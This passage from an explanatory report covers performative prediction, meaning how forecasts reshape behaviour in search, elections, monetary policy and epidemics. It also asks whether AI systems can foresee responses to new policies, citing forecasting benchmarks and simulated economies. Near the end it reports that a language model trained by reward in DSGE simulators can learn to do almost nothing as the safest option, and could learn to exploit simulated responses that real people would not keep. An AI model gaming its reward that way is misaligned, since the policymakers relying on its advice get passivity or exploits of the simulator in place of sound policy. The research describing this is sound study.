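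In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by letting developers choose at random among several models. They study "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model after every observation. An algorithm's regret is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single model on the same observations. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per observation shrinks to zero, even when each observation depends on the model the algorithm has just chosen. They prove that a random choice among all the models such an algorithm has used is performatively stable, however people respond. This means that no single model would have a lower loss, on average, than the mixture on the data that the mixture generates. Standard methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each observation, are no-regret if the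 loss is convex.

The example of the ministry that imposes distancing only when forecast infections exceed 5,000 shows both the strength and the limits of this result. No single forecast is stable in that case. If the forecaster repeats the last outcome, the forecasts alternate between 2,000 and 10,000 forever. If the forecaster averages all past outcomes, starting with a forecast of 10,000, the next forecasts are 2,000, 6,000, 4,667, 6,000 and 5,200, and they gradually settle around 5,000. In hindsight, no fixed forecast would have had a lower average squared error on those outcomes. But each forecast is still wrong by thousands, as were the forecasts chosen at random between 5,000 and 5,001.

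Finding a stable mixture also takes many deployments. With ordinary gradient descent and a convex loss, halving the remaining error can take four times as many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method in which each halving adds roughly the same number of deployments, in proportion to the number of parameters. If εβ/γ is 1 or less, developers can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo don't expect this condition to hold often, and call the assumption that predictions have only a weak and gradual influence "patently false in practice". For example, when doctors treat only patients above a risk cutoff, a small change in predicted risk can abruptly change a patient's outcome.

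Even the faster method may need too many deployments for a government. Farina and Perdomo's example is a large social media platform, which might replace a model a few dozen times a year. A ministry that revises its model once a year would need decades to make that many changes, and people's responses might change in the meantime.

### From a trial to a whole country

Governments often try a model in one region before using it more widely. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how much they can learn from such a trial if people in the trial and in the wider population both react to the model. It describes a job center in Bavaria that predicts which newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work for a long time, and offers them training. If the training works, those people find jobs sooner, and the center retrains its model on data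 that its own offers have changed. The German employment service then has to judge whether the model will work in the rest of the country.

In the worst case, people in the trial make the predictions come true and everyone else makes them fail. A developer would see more and more successful predictions until the national launch. Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on the error, based partly on the sample size and the share of people in the sample who responded to the predictions. If 200 of 1,000 drivers testing a navigation app change their route because of its predictions, that share is 20%, and the company can use it to estimate how many other drivers will respond.

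In an example based on German labor-market records from 1975 to 2017, the more people a job center assigns to training because of the predictions, the less it can guarantee about the model's accuracy elsewhere. A government therefore faces a trade-off between changing people's prospects and learning from the results. But retraining on the altered data can sometimes improve the guarantee.

These limits depend on people's responses changing gradually as the model changes, which would not happen if the center offered training to everyone above a fixed risk score. They are also worst-case limits, so they don't show that trials are usually misleading.

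### A map without memory

The distribution map depends only on the model currently in use, so an agency that uses the same model in two different years gets the same distribution of data, whatever it did in between. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an environment that always reacts to a model as though it were the first one. In practice, drivers who have been sent into a traffic jam may trust the next prediction less, and loan applicants can get better at improving their scores.

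The map also has to stay the same when other things change, which makes it a structural relationship in Lucas's sense. A bank might estimate how applicants respond to its scores while interest rates are low, then find that they respond differently when rates rise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner defend the assumption because it separates the model's effect on the data from every other cause of change. It is useful for that purpose, but an agency that sees its data change still has to work out the cause.

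Several researchers have added memory to the map, and Farina and Perdomo extend their result on random mixtures to that case. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for outside change. In their model, a share α of the data comes from a source that the model can't influence and that may drift over time, and only the rest responds to the model. The condition for retraining to work becomes

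ε < γ / [(1 − α)β].

The outside data make retraining more stable. When each extra 1,000 in the bus forecast attracted 1,250 riders, the forecasts grew without limit. If half the data came from a source with an average ridership of 10 whatever the agency did, average ridership in the combined data would be 10 + 0.625θ, and retraining would settle at about 26.7. But if the outside source changes over time, the stable forecast changes too. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining keeps up if the outside changes are slow but can fail if they are fast and unpredictable.

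A similar cycle occurs when language models are trained on text that earlier models generated. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects performative stability to "model collapse", in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lose some of the variety in the original text. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof that retraining converges if generated text makes up a small enough share of the training data. An AI advisor built on a language model could therefore learn from a public debate that its earlier advice had shaped. Training it on text from people who had never encountered that advice would help to limit the effect.

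### Finding the better model

Both the retraining theorem and the search for an optimal model require information that developers rarely have. The theorem sets a limit on ε, but a developer who has used only one model has no data on how people respond to other models. Small errors in estimating that response can also change the stable forecast greatly. If average ridership is 10 + 0.98θ, the stable forecast is 500, and if it is 10 + 0.99θ, the stable forecast is 1,000.

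*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which two maps with a sensitivity of exactly 1 are almost impossible to tell apart but have stable points near opposite ends of the range. The paper tests a method that produces a set of possible outcomes, which must include the true one with a chosen probability. With 5,000 or more observations, the set contained both possible outcomes more than 99.7% of the time, so it included the true outcome but didn't help predict which one would occur. More observations did not help, because the construction made the two maps more alike as the sample grew.

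Miller and colleagues suggest finding an optimal model by first estimating the distribution map and then calculating which model would do best. The bus agency could try forecasts of 10,000 and 14,000, observe ridership of 12,500 and 13,500, and conclude that each extra 1,000 in the forecast attracts 250 more riders. It could then calculate the optimal forecast of 20,000 without trying it. This works if ridership rises linearly with the forecast. But suppose that only 14,000 people live near enough to use the bus. The two trials would give the same results, and the agency would still choose 20,000. Ridership would stop at 14,000, and the loss would be −80, worse than the −88.9 at the stable forecast.

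More data from the same two trials would not reveal this mistake. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves a related result for a developer who knows the form of the map but only a range for each of its parameters. Part of the possible error is proportional to the width of those ranges, and collecting more observations of the original population does not remove that part.

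Developers can avoid modeling people's responses by trying slightly different models and moving toward those that do better in use. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) develops one such method. The method assumes that performative risk changes smoothly, and it is only guaranteed to reach a point where small changes bring no further improvement, which may not be the best model overall. Miller and colleagues identify conditions under which performative risk has only one low point, so this kind of search does find the best model, though usually slowly. Each step also exposes people to a model that may be worse than the last. A video platform can run such trials on a small share of its users every day, but a finance ministry can't try dozens of slightly different tax forecasts on the same economy.

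## How strongly do published forecasts change behavior?

Researchers have measured how much forecasts and displayed predictions change what people do, using experiments that search engines run on their users and elections that sometimes come close to being experiments. The effects range from undetectable to a search result losing more than half its clicks. There is much less evidence on epidemic forecasts, and almost none on forecasts of advanced AI.

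### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Forecasts usually follow news that would have changed behavior anyway. Suppose hospital admissions rise, epidemiologists forecast a surge, and restaurant bookings fall by 20%. Many diners will already have heard about the admissions or know someone who is ill. If bookings fell by 15% in a similar city where nobody saw the forecast, the forecast accounts for about 5 percentage points of the drop.

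Online rankings raise the same difficulty, because people click on the top result partly because it is at the top and partly because it is often the best. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a website where people hire professionals, which began swapping some of its search results at random. Position mattered, but much less than the company had estimated from data without random swaps.

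A good study therefore needs people to see different forecasts for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Researchers can assign forecasts at random, compare behavior in the days just before and after a release, or compare places that happened to get more coverage of it with places that got less.

Sometimes a forecaster's mistake helps researchers measure how a forecast affects behavior. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that the odds of a Republican win on a betting market then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. But this was a single evening, and traders may have misread the same counts themselves rather than reacted to the forecast.

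### Search rankings and performative power

A search ranking is in effect a prediction of which result a user will want. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the ranking affects the choice. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the page appeared. Over five months, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google. When it moved the top result down one place, that result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. When it moved the top result down two places, the share fell by 27 percentage points.

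The experiment was designed to estimate performative power, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) had defined as a measure of how far a firm can change what people do through its algorithm:

performative power = the largest value, over all actions a in A, of the average of |z(a₀) − z(a)|

Here a₀ is what the firm does now, A is a set of things it could do instead, and z(a) is what a given person does under action a. In the search experiment, z is 1 if the user clicks on the result that Google ranked first and 0 otherwise. Moving that result down one place changed the average of z by 0.19, so Google's performative power in this sense is at least 0.19. Moving it down two places raised the minimum to 0.27. Google might have more effective options that the experiment didn't test.

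Because the formula ignores the direction of each change, opposite reactions don't cancel out. If a forecast keeps 10% of voters at home and brings out a different 10%, turnout stays the same, but the forecaster's performative power is 0.2. A small value can also matter commercially. Hardt and colleagues calculate from earlier data that showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second gains 0.0048 clicks per viewing, a 21% increase over the second slot.

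The experiment also shows why clicks alone are not enough to judge a search engine's ranking. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, even if Google had ranked it second or third. Each order was therefore close to performatively stable, meaning that an engine that learned from the resulting clicks would have changed it little. Still, the order did not fully determine the clicks, since Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did there.

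The main weakness is the sample, since the researchers recruited the participants personally or by email. The experiment also changed only some searches, and only slightly. If a search engine made its results consistently worse, users might stop trusting the top result, and the effect of position would shrink.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Voting takes more effort than clicking, and people have more reason to vote if they think the result will be close. Several studies have tested whether forecasts affect turnout in this way.

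Two of the studies use French elections. Before a change in the law, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the result. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, use the reform to estimate how this affected voting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* studies a presidential run-off in which Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls while the French were still voting.

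*Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) studies 52 Swiss referendums. The last national poll usually comes out 11 days before the vote, when people can already vote by mail, and the canton of Geneva records how many ballots arrive each day. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) reports field experiments in the United States in which some voters saw polls showing a close race and others saw polls showing a clear lead.

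Westwood, Messing and Lelkes had 1,171 people play a voting game. Each player belonged to a team, saw a forecast of its chance of winning, and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

| Study | What people learned | Effect on turnout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton and colleagues | The result, from exit polls | Down about 11 points | The news was close to certain, unlike most forecasts |
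| *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* | Exit polls, before voting ended | Down 3 to 4 points | The comparison is with other rounds and elections, which may have differed in other ways |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | A poll one standard deviation closer | Up 0.4 points on each of the next three days | The daily data cover one canton, where nearly everyone votes by mail |
| Gerber and colleagues | Polls showing a close race or a clear lead | No detectable effect | The polls may not have changed beliefs enough |
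| Westwood and colleagues | A 70% or 90% chance for one side, compared with 50% | Down 3.4 or 6.9 points | It was a game with small stakes |

The Swiss study is the most convincing evidence about an ordinary forecast. Turnout was no different before close polls came out than before lopsided ones, so voters had apparently not anticipated the news. Turnout rose the day after a close poll came out, whereas political advertising increased only after three days, too late to explain the rise. Turnout was still higher on referendum day, so close polls didn't just make people vote earlier.

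Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the American experiments found no effect because voters in both groups could see other polls before election day. If so, both groups may have held the same beliefs by the time they decided whether to vote. Other field experiments have found an effect. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) report that messages designed to make an election seem closer increased turnout.

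Forecasts can also change who votes. In Switzerland, close polls brought out more supporters of the trailing side and raised its share of the vote. But in the French territories, knowing the exit poll results made people more likely to vote for the winner. To publish a forecast that would still be right after voters reacted to it, a forecaster would need to know which effect was stronger.

How forecasters express a lead also matters. In a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans, Westwood and colleagues described the same hypothetical Senate race in two ways. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5% on average. Those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, which was equivalent given the polling error, expected 64.6%. In the voting game, extreme probabilities reduced voting, but extreme vote shares had no detectable effect.

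Gelman (2020), in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, reviews the dispute that followed. The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the experiment showed people to be underconfident. His objection has some basis, since people who saw the 87% figure put the candidate's chance at only about 70%. But they also expected far too large a margin, and that expectation may be what keeps them at home.

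Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who had run similar experiments, found no significant effect on stated intentions to vote among 854 people. Westwood's team replied that researchers can't detect much by asking about intentions, because 93% of people in the team's own survey said they would vote. Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether probabilistic forecasts could swing an election. It is well established that forecasts change beliefs, but only plausible that they change turnout in real elections.

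### Central banks: predictions and promises

When a central bank talks about future interest rates, people have to decide whether it is making a prediction or a promise. In August 2011, the Federal Reserve said that economic conditions were likely to justify exceptionally low rates at least through mid-2013. People who took this as a prediction of two more weak years had a reason to save, while those who took it as a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery had a reason to borrow and spend. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) called predictions of this kind "Delphic", after the oracle, and promises "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast.

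A central bank can make a promise about its own interest rate come true by keeping it, but it can't do the same for a growth forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the bank loses some of its reputation for accuracy, but if it breaks a promise, people may ignore the next one.

Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement by looking at market prices in the half hour around it, when little other news arrives. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, found that after the Federal Reserve surprised markets with higher rates, private forecasters raised their forecasts of economic growth. Higher rates should slow growth, so Nakamura and Steinsson inferred that people had read the announcement as a sign that the Fed was optimistic about the economy.

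Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, offer another reason why forecasters might expect more growth after the Fed raises rates. A strong jobs report can lead to both the rate rise and the higher forecasts, even if forecasters learn nothing from the Fed. Price changes in the half hour around the Fed's announcement exclude the effect of the jobs report, but forecasters' revisions cover a longer period and can still reflect it. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for such news, the evidence that forecasters were learning from the Fed became much weaker.

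A randomized trial avoids this problem. *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports a trial that gave nearly 20,000 Americans different pieces of information about inflation. Reading the Federal Reserve's full statement changed people's expectations about as much as being told its inflation target. A news article about the same meeting had half the effect. These figures measure expectations, and a household can change its forecast of inflation without changing what it buys.

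### Epidemic forecasts and voluntary caution

People took many precautions against Covid-19 before governments required them. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone records of visits to more than 2 million American businesses. They compared businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a border where legal restrictions differed. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. People responded strongly to the number of deaths reported in their county.

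This shows that information about an epidemic can change behavior greatly without a government order. But the information was about past deaths, so the study doesn't show how much a forecast adds to such news.

A ministry can't assume that a more alarming forecast will make people more careful. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, randomly showed people in the United States and Britain high or low expert estimates of how infectious the virus was. Those who came to think it more infectious were less willing to keep their distance, perhaps because they thought they would catch it anyway. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

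### Warnings about individuals

A warning about one student usually takes effect through a teacher or counselor, as in Perdomo's example of schools that help students below a threshold. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses almost a decade of data to evaluate a real system that predicts which students will drop out. Students just above and just below the cutoff for a warning should be nearly alike, so a gap in their graduation rates would suggest that the warning had an effect. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the results are also consistent with no effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far from the cutoff.

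The system did rank students accurately by their risk of dropping out. That accuracy is ambiguous evidence of success, because many of the warnings would have turned out wrong if schools had helped most of the flagged students stay enrolled.

Other familiar examples have less evidence. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges an applicant a higher rate because a model predicts default, and the higher payments then cause the default. This could well happen, but they offer it as an illustration. To measure the effect, a bank would have to randomly charge similar applicants different rates.

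### Forecasts of technology

Moore's law is the best-known case of a technology forecast that became a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how the Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Companies, investors and governments could then plan their research around the same schedule.

The roadmaps show that the industry used Moore's law as a target, but they don't show how much faster chips improved as a result. The forecast plausibly sped up progress, but there was no second chip industry without it to compare with, and competition might have produced much the same progress. The forecast also couldn't have come true unless engineers were able to make the components smaller.

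The same work argues that forecasts of advanced AI affect regulation as well as investment. Optimistic forecasts make regulation seem more urgent, while pessimistic ones may make governments complacent. A forecast that AI will arrive soon could therefore speed its arrival by attracting investment, but also delay it by prompting regulation. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, similarly warns that expert forecasts of world events could influence decision-makers and markets, making the predicted events more likely. Neither work measures these effects.

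The effect of published forecasts on behavior would be hard to measure from the historical record. For example, between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and gave investors a reason to spend more on AI whether or not they had seen any survey.

The possible feedback also makes investment weaker evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats rising investment as a robust sign that the industry expects progress soon. But if investors are acting on published forecasts, an analyst who cites their spending to support those forecasts is partly counting the same opinion twice.

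### When to expect a large effect

A forecast can change behavior only if it reaches people, so the Swiss study compared cantons that had different amounts of newspaper coverage of polls for the same referendum. When a poll was one standard deviation closer than average, one standard deviation more coverage raised turnout by about 0.5 percentage points. Editors might cover polls more where readers already care about the vote, so Bursztyn and colleagues also looked at coverage in newspapers whose main market was in another canton. Turnout was higher where people had more exposure to close polls through these newspapers.

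To change behavior, a forecast also has to tell people something they don't already know. Before national polls began in 1998, a close referendum raised turnout only in municipalities that usually voted like the country as a whole, where people could judge national opinion from their neighbors. Once there were polls, close referendums raised turnout about equally in those municipalities and in the others.

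Trust probably matters too. It may explain why people in the inflation trial responded less to a news article than to the Federal Reserve's own statement, but the article also contained different information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust.

Forecasts may change behavior more when people can respond easily. That would explain why the largest effect is on clicks, which take almost no effort, and why dropout warnings, which take a school months of work to act on, had no clear effect. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, a trusted forecast of a new tax on share sales would have a large effect, since investors could sell the same afternoon. A forecast of higher property taxes in ten years would probably change little at first, because few people would move house over it.

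## Can current AI systems foresee how people will respond to a new policy?

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary political and economic events about as well as the best human forecasters. This is weak evidence that they can predict how people will respond to a policy no government has tried, and few researchers have tested that ability directly. Economists and central banks already rely on AI for analysis, so they need to know how far skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to predicting responses to untried policies.

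### AI in economic policy

Jason Furman, who was President Obama's top economist, said in October 2026 that if he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers again, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff members. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) describes a website of economic data and analysis that Furman built in his spare time, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. Such work used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. Furman thought the systems were more reliable on facts than any human, if other AI agents check the results, but better at routine analysis than at new ideas.

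Other former officials disagreed, and *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects their replies. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that much of the job was explaining how the data related to the president's agenda, which requires an ability to read the room that AI lacks. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that Furman's junior staff had gone on to run important institutions. Casey Mulligan, who had built AI tools at two federal offices, found that the tools increased the demand for economists. These arguments are mostly about staffing and don't settle whether an AI system can predict for a president what a new tax would do.

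Central banks use AI for narrower tasks. At the Bank of Japan, AI agents draft analyses of financial markets and economists then edit them, according to slides by Nakamura. Since 2023, the Czech National Bank has compared a machine-learning model with its own economists, giving both the same data on the same day. The model estimates economic growth in the current quarter from early signs such as electricity use and truck traffic. It combines 1,000 simple models that each use a random part of the data. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), its average error was 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the economists, who could use all the bank's models and their own judgment.

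This is an impressive result, but the model is estimating the effect of decisions that people have mostly made already, which doesn't require information about why they made them. To choose an interest rate, a central bank has to predict decisions that people haven't made yet. The same bank faced this problem in 2022, when inflation reached 18%. It relied on a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which simulates an economy where households and firms look ahead and random shocks occur. In *Governor's Lecture at MIT* (Michl, 2026), the bank's governor recalls that the model's results implied raising the interest rate from 7% to 8%, 9%, 10% or even higher. The board kept it at 7%, partly because Czech companies had started to borrow in euros at lower rates, which the model didn't account for.

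So a model built from individual decisions, the kind that many economists hoped would survive Lucas's critique, left out a way for firms to avoid the policy. Inflation was back down to 2% by February 2024. That doesn't prove the model's advice was wrong, because world commodity prices had also fallen and nobody knows what a 10% rate would have done.

The bank has since used machine learning to forecast inflation too. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, by Blaha, Botka and colleagues, combines many simple models to forecast a range of possible inflation rates. In an earlier experiment, the Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, the bank considered it an advantage that such models work "independently of any specific economic theory". That may be an advantage under familiar conditions, but a model fitted only to past inflation does not represent how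 firms would respond to an interest rate they had never faced. Lucas criticized the models of the 1970s for the same reason.

Governments without AI aren't especially good at predicting how people will respond to a policy. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls seeing policies written overnight in Downing Street by "four blokes from the same school". Gilbert's main example is a 2014 British reform that paid private companies to supervise offenders, with part of the payment tied to results. The Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22% more offenses each, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Gilbert thinks anyone working in the field could have predicted the failure, because data on reoffending take two years to arrive and can't be attributed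 to any one company. Even without special insight into human behavior, an AI advisor could help in a case like this by drawing a minister's attention to objections that probation staff had already made.

### How well AI forecasts ordinary events

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts of real events on an index. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who puts every chance at 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these scores:

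| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) | 68.9 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models with no special tuning | Just over 61 |

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty, but it says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI more directly. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems still lost by 12 points, so a government's choice of system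 matters a great deal.

Some forecasters who doubted AI have changed their minds. A year before publishing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, including first.

AI systems have done worse at forecasting AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One of Alexander's examples is that in the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Ordinary forecasting questions often have useful precedents, such as how often incumbents lose or how fast prices usually rise. Precedents are a poor guide to AI progress, and they may also be a poor guide to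 how people will respond to an untried policy.

### From predicting events to predicting effects

Alexander distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that unemployment will be high next year. A conditional forecast gives that chance if the government cuts taxes. A causal forecast gives the difference the tax cut itself would make. The last two sound alike, but high unemployment can be more likely if the government cuts taxes even when the cut itself would make it less likely.

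Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries have weak economies, and that governments are much more likely to cut taxes when the economy is weak.

| Economy | Countries that cut taxes | High unemployment a year later | Countries that did not | High unemployment a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 9 (60%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Strong | 10 | 1 (10%) | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| All | 25 | 10 (40%) | 75 | 18 (24%) |

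In an example with 100 countries, an AI system that knows only whether a country has cut taxes should put the chance of high unemployment at 40% if it has and 24% if it has not. Both forecasts are accurate, but a minister who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that tax cuts cause unemployment. In this example, tax cuts reduce unemployment in both weak and strong economies. If all 100 countries cut taxes, 20 would have high unemployment, compared with 32 if none did.

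An AI system can try to correct for this by making a separate forecast for each set of circumstances, as the table does for weak and strong economies. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but not for a machine. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar, but that no study has measured how well it works. The correction fails if the system leaves out a circumstance that matters. Even when it succeeds, it gives only the effect of past tax cuts. If people expected those cuts to be temporary, their response is a poor guide to how people would respond to a permanent cut.

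AI systems had trouble even with conditional questions. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and sometimes seemed to misunderstand the conditional ones. Experts told Alexander that AI systems were gradually getting better at conditional questions but were probably still worse than the best human forecasters. A new test was due within months.

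### What happens in simulated economies

Researchers can rerun a simulated economy under a different policy, which they can't do with a real country. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) presents DSGE-Gym, which tests whether machine-learning models can predict what happens in simulated economies after conditions or policies change. The paper mentions ten economies in places but specifies and tests eight. The smallest has 11 variables, and the largest, which the European Central Bank developed, has 230.

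Xu trained five kinds of model on data from each economy under its usual policy. They ranged from a simple linear formula to a transformer, the type of neural network that language models are based on. Each model predicted the next quarter's variables from the current ones and the upcoming shocks. Xu measured the errors relative to how much the variables normally vary.

The models did well on familiar data, with errors between 0.004 and 0.08. When Xu made the shocks five times their usual size, the errors of the most flexible networks rose to as much as about 40 times their normal level. In the simplest economy, the transformer's error was 3.8, compared with 0.25 for the linear formula. The flexible networks had fitted the familiar data closely, but those data did not determine what the networks would predict on unfamiliar data.

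Xu also changed the policies and trained a second set of models on cases the simulated economy had generated under a range of policies and shocks. The second set's training data was more varied than the first's, but no larger. The table gives the transformer's errors.

| New policy | Trained under the old policy | Trained on varied cases |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending rises from about 20% to 25% of output | 2.91 | 0.30 |
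| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Government stabilizes its debt more aggressively | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Central banks respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Stronger response to inflation, in the 230-variable economy | 0.16 | 0.25 |

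The first four policies move the economy outside its usual range. For example, when starting a firm becomes cheaper, the number of firms settles at about 12.4 instead of 8.7, a level the old data covered barely or not at all. Across the five kinds of model, training on varied cases cut errors under these policies by a factor of roughly 10 to 280, and by about 670 for the linear formula in the economy with new firms. The last four policies keep the economy closer to its normal state, so the old patterns were still nearly right and varied training could help little. In the largest economy, it made the transformer worse, apparently because the network was too small to learn so many different cases.

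As Xu points out, the policies in the test lay within the range of policies in the varied training data, so the improvement doesn't show that the networks can foresee the effects of a policy they have never encountered. Xu has not yet run a harder test that leaves one group of policies out of training. The networks also received the size of each shock in advance, which no real forecaster does, and predicted only one quarter ahead.

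A larger difficulty is that the correct answers come from an economic model. DSGE-Gym measures how well a network reproduces the model's predictions, not whether real people would behave that way. Xu warns that generated data can be "confidently wrong" if the real economy differs from the model. If the Czech National Bank had trained a network on cases from its old DSGE model, the network might have given a very precise prediction of the effect of a 10% interest rate without accounting for companies switching to euros.

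Even a slightly simplified version of the right theory can mislead. Xu tested a linear approximation of the true model that is accurate near the economy's normal state. Under extreme shocks, its error was about 0.80, more than twice that of a basic neural network with no economic theory built in.

*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) describes a way to train a language model to make policy inside simulators like these. The model receives the state of the economy and a measure of how public discussion of it has changed, then chooses an action, such as a change in monetary policy. The simulator calculates the next period, and the model earns a reward for bringing inflation, output and other variables closer to their targets. Learning is difficult because an action's harms are immediate while its benefits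 may take several quarters to arrive, so a model can learn to do almost nothing as the safest option.

This method judges advice by its consequences in the simulator, which is better than judging it by how plausible it sounds. But each action enters the simulator as a temporary shock. If the language model always cut interest rates when output fell, real firms would come to expect the cuts. The simulated firms would keep making decisions suited to the old policy rule unless the researchers also changed the rule in the simulator. An AI could therefore learn to exploit the kind of response that Lucas said would not last. Dubey and colleagues say that the simulators are "not an oracle for the real economy".

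### Asking AI to play the public

Other researchers have language models play the people or organizations that a policy affects. A simulated landlord can respond to a rent cap that appears in no past data, so this approach seems to avoid relying on old patterns. The responses often sound convincing, so it is tempting not to check them. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 such studies, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they seemed plausible.

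Le and colleagues built a dataset called Policy-Cast from 1,260 policies on AI and 711 expert analyses. Language models had to predict whether a policy would pass, whom it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. A small model trained on earlier policies scored 0.85 out of 1 at telling benefit from harm. Much larger models without that training scored 0.68 at best, and always giving the more common answer scored 0.38.

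Predictions were worse when a separate AI agent played each group, such as chipmakers or AI laboratories, than when one model considered all the groups together. Scores for benefit and harm were 0.07 to 0.12 lower. Letting the agents talk to one another for many rounds did not consistently improve the predictions.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether the simulated organizations were responding to incentives at all. Le and colleagues took 121 proposals that one agent had made and another had accepted, and replayed them with different information. The second agent took the suggested action 5.8% of the time when it received no proposal, 35.5% when it received the full argument for the action, and 40.5% when the instructions listed the action as an option with no argument.

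A ministry could get the same effect if it used simulated landlords to predict whether real ones would sell before a rent cap. Mentioning a sale in the prompt might lead the simulated landlords to sell, while few might consider it if the prompt left it out. Real landlords find their own options, and those that officials overlooked are often the ones that undermine a policy.

The models in these experiments were trained on data from no later than about 2024, so current ones may do better. But a high score on Policy-Cast would still not show that a model can predict behavior, because many of the correct answers are judgments by experts or researchers about who gains and loses. Recognizing that an export ban will hurt a chipmaker is fairly easy, but a government also needs to know whether the chipmaker will design a new chip that falls just outside the ban.

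### When the AI already knows what happened

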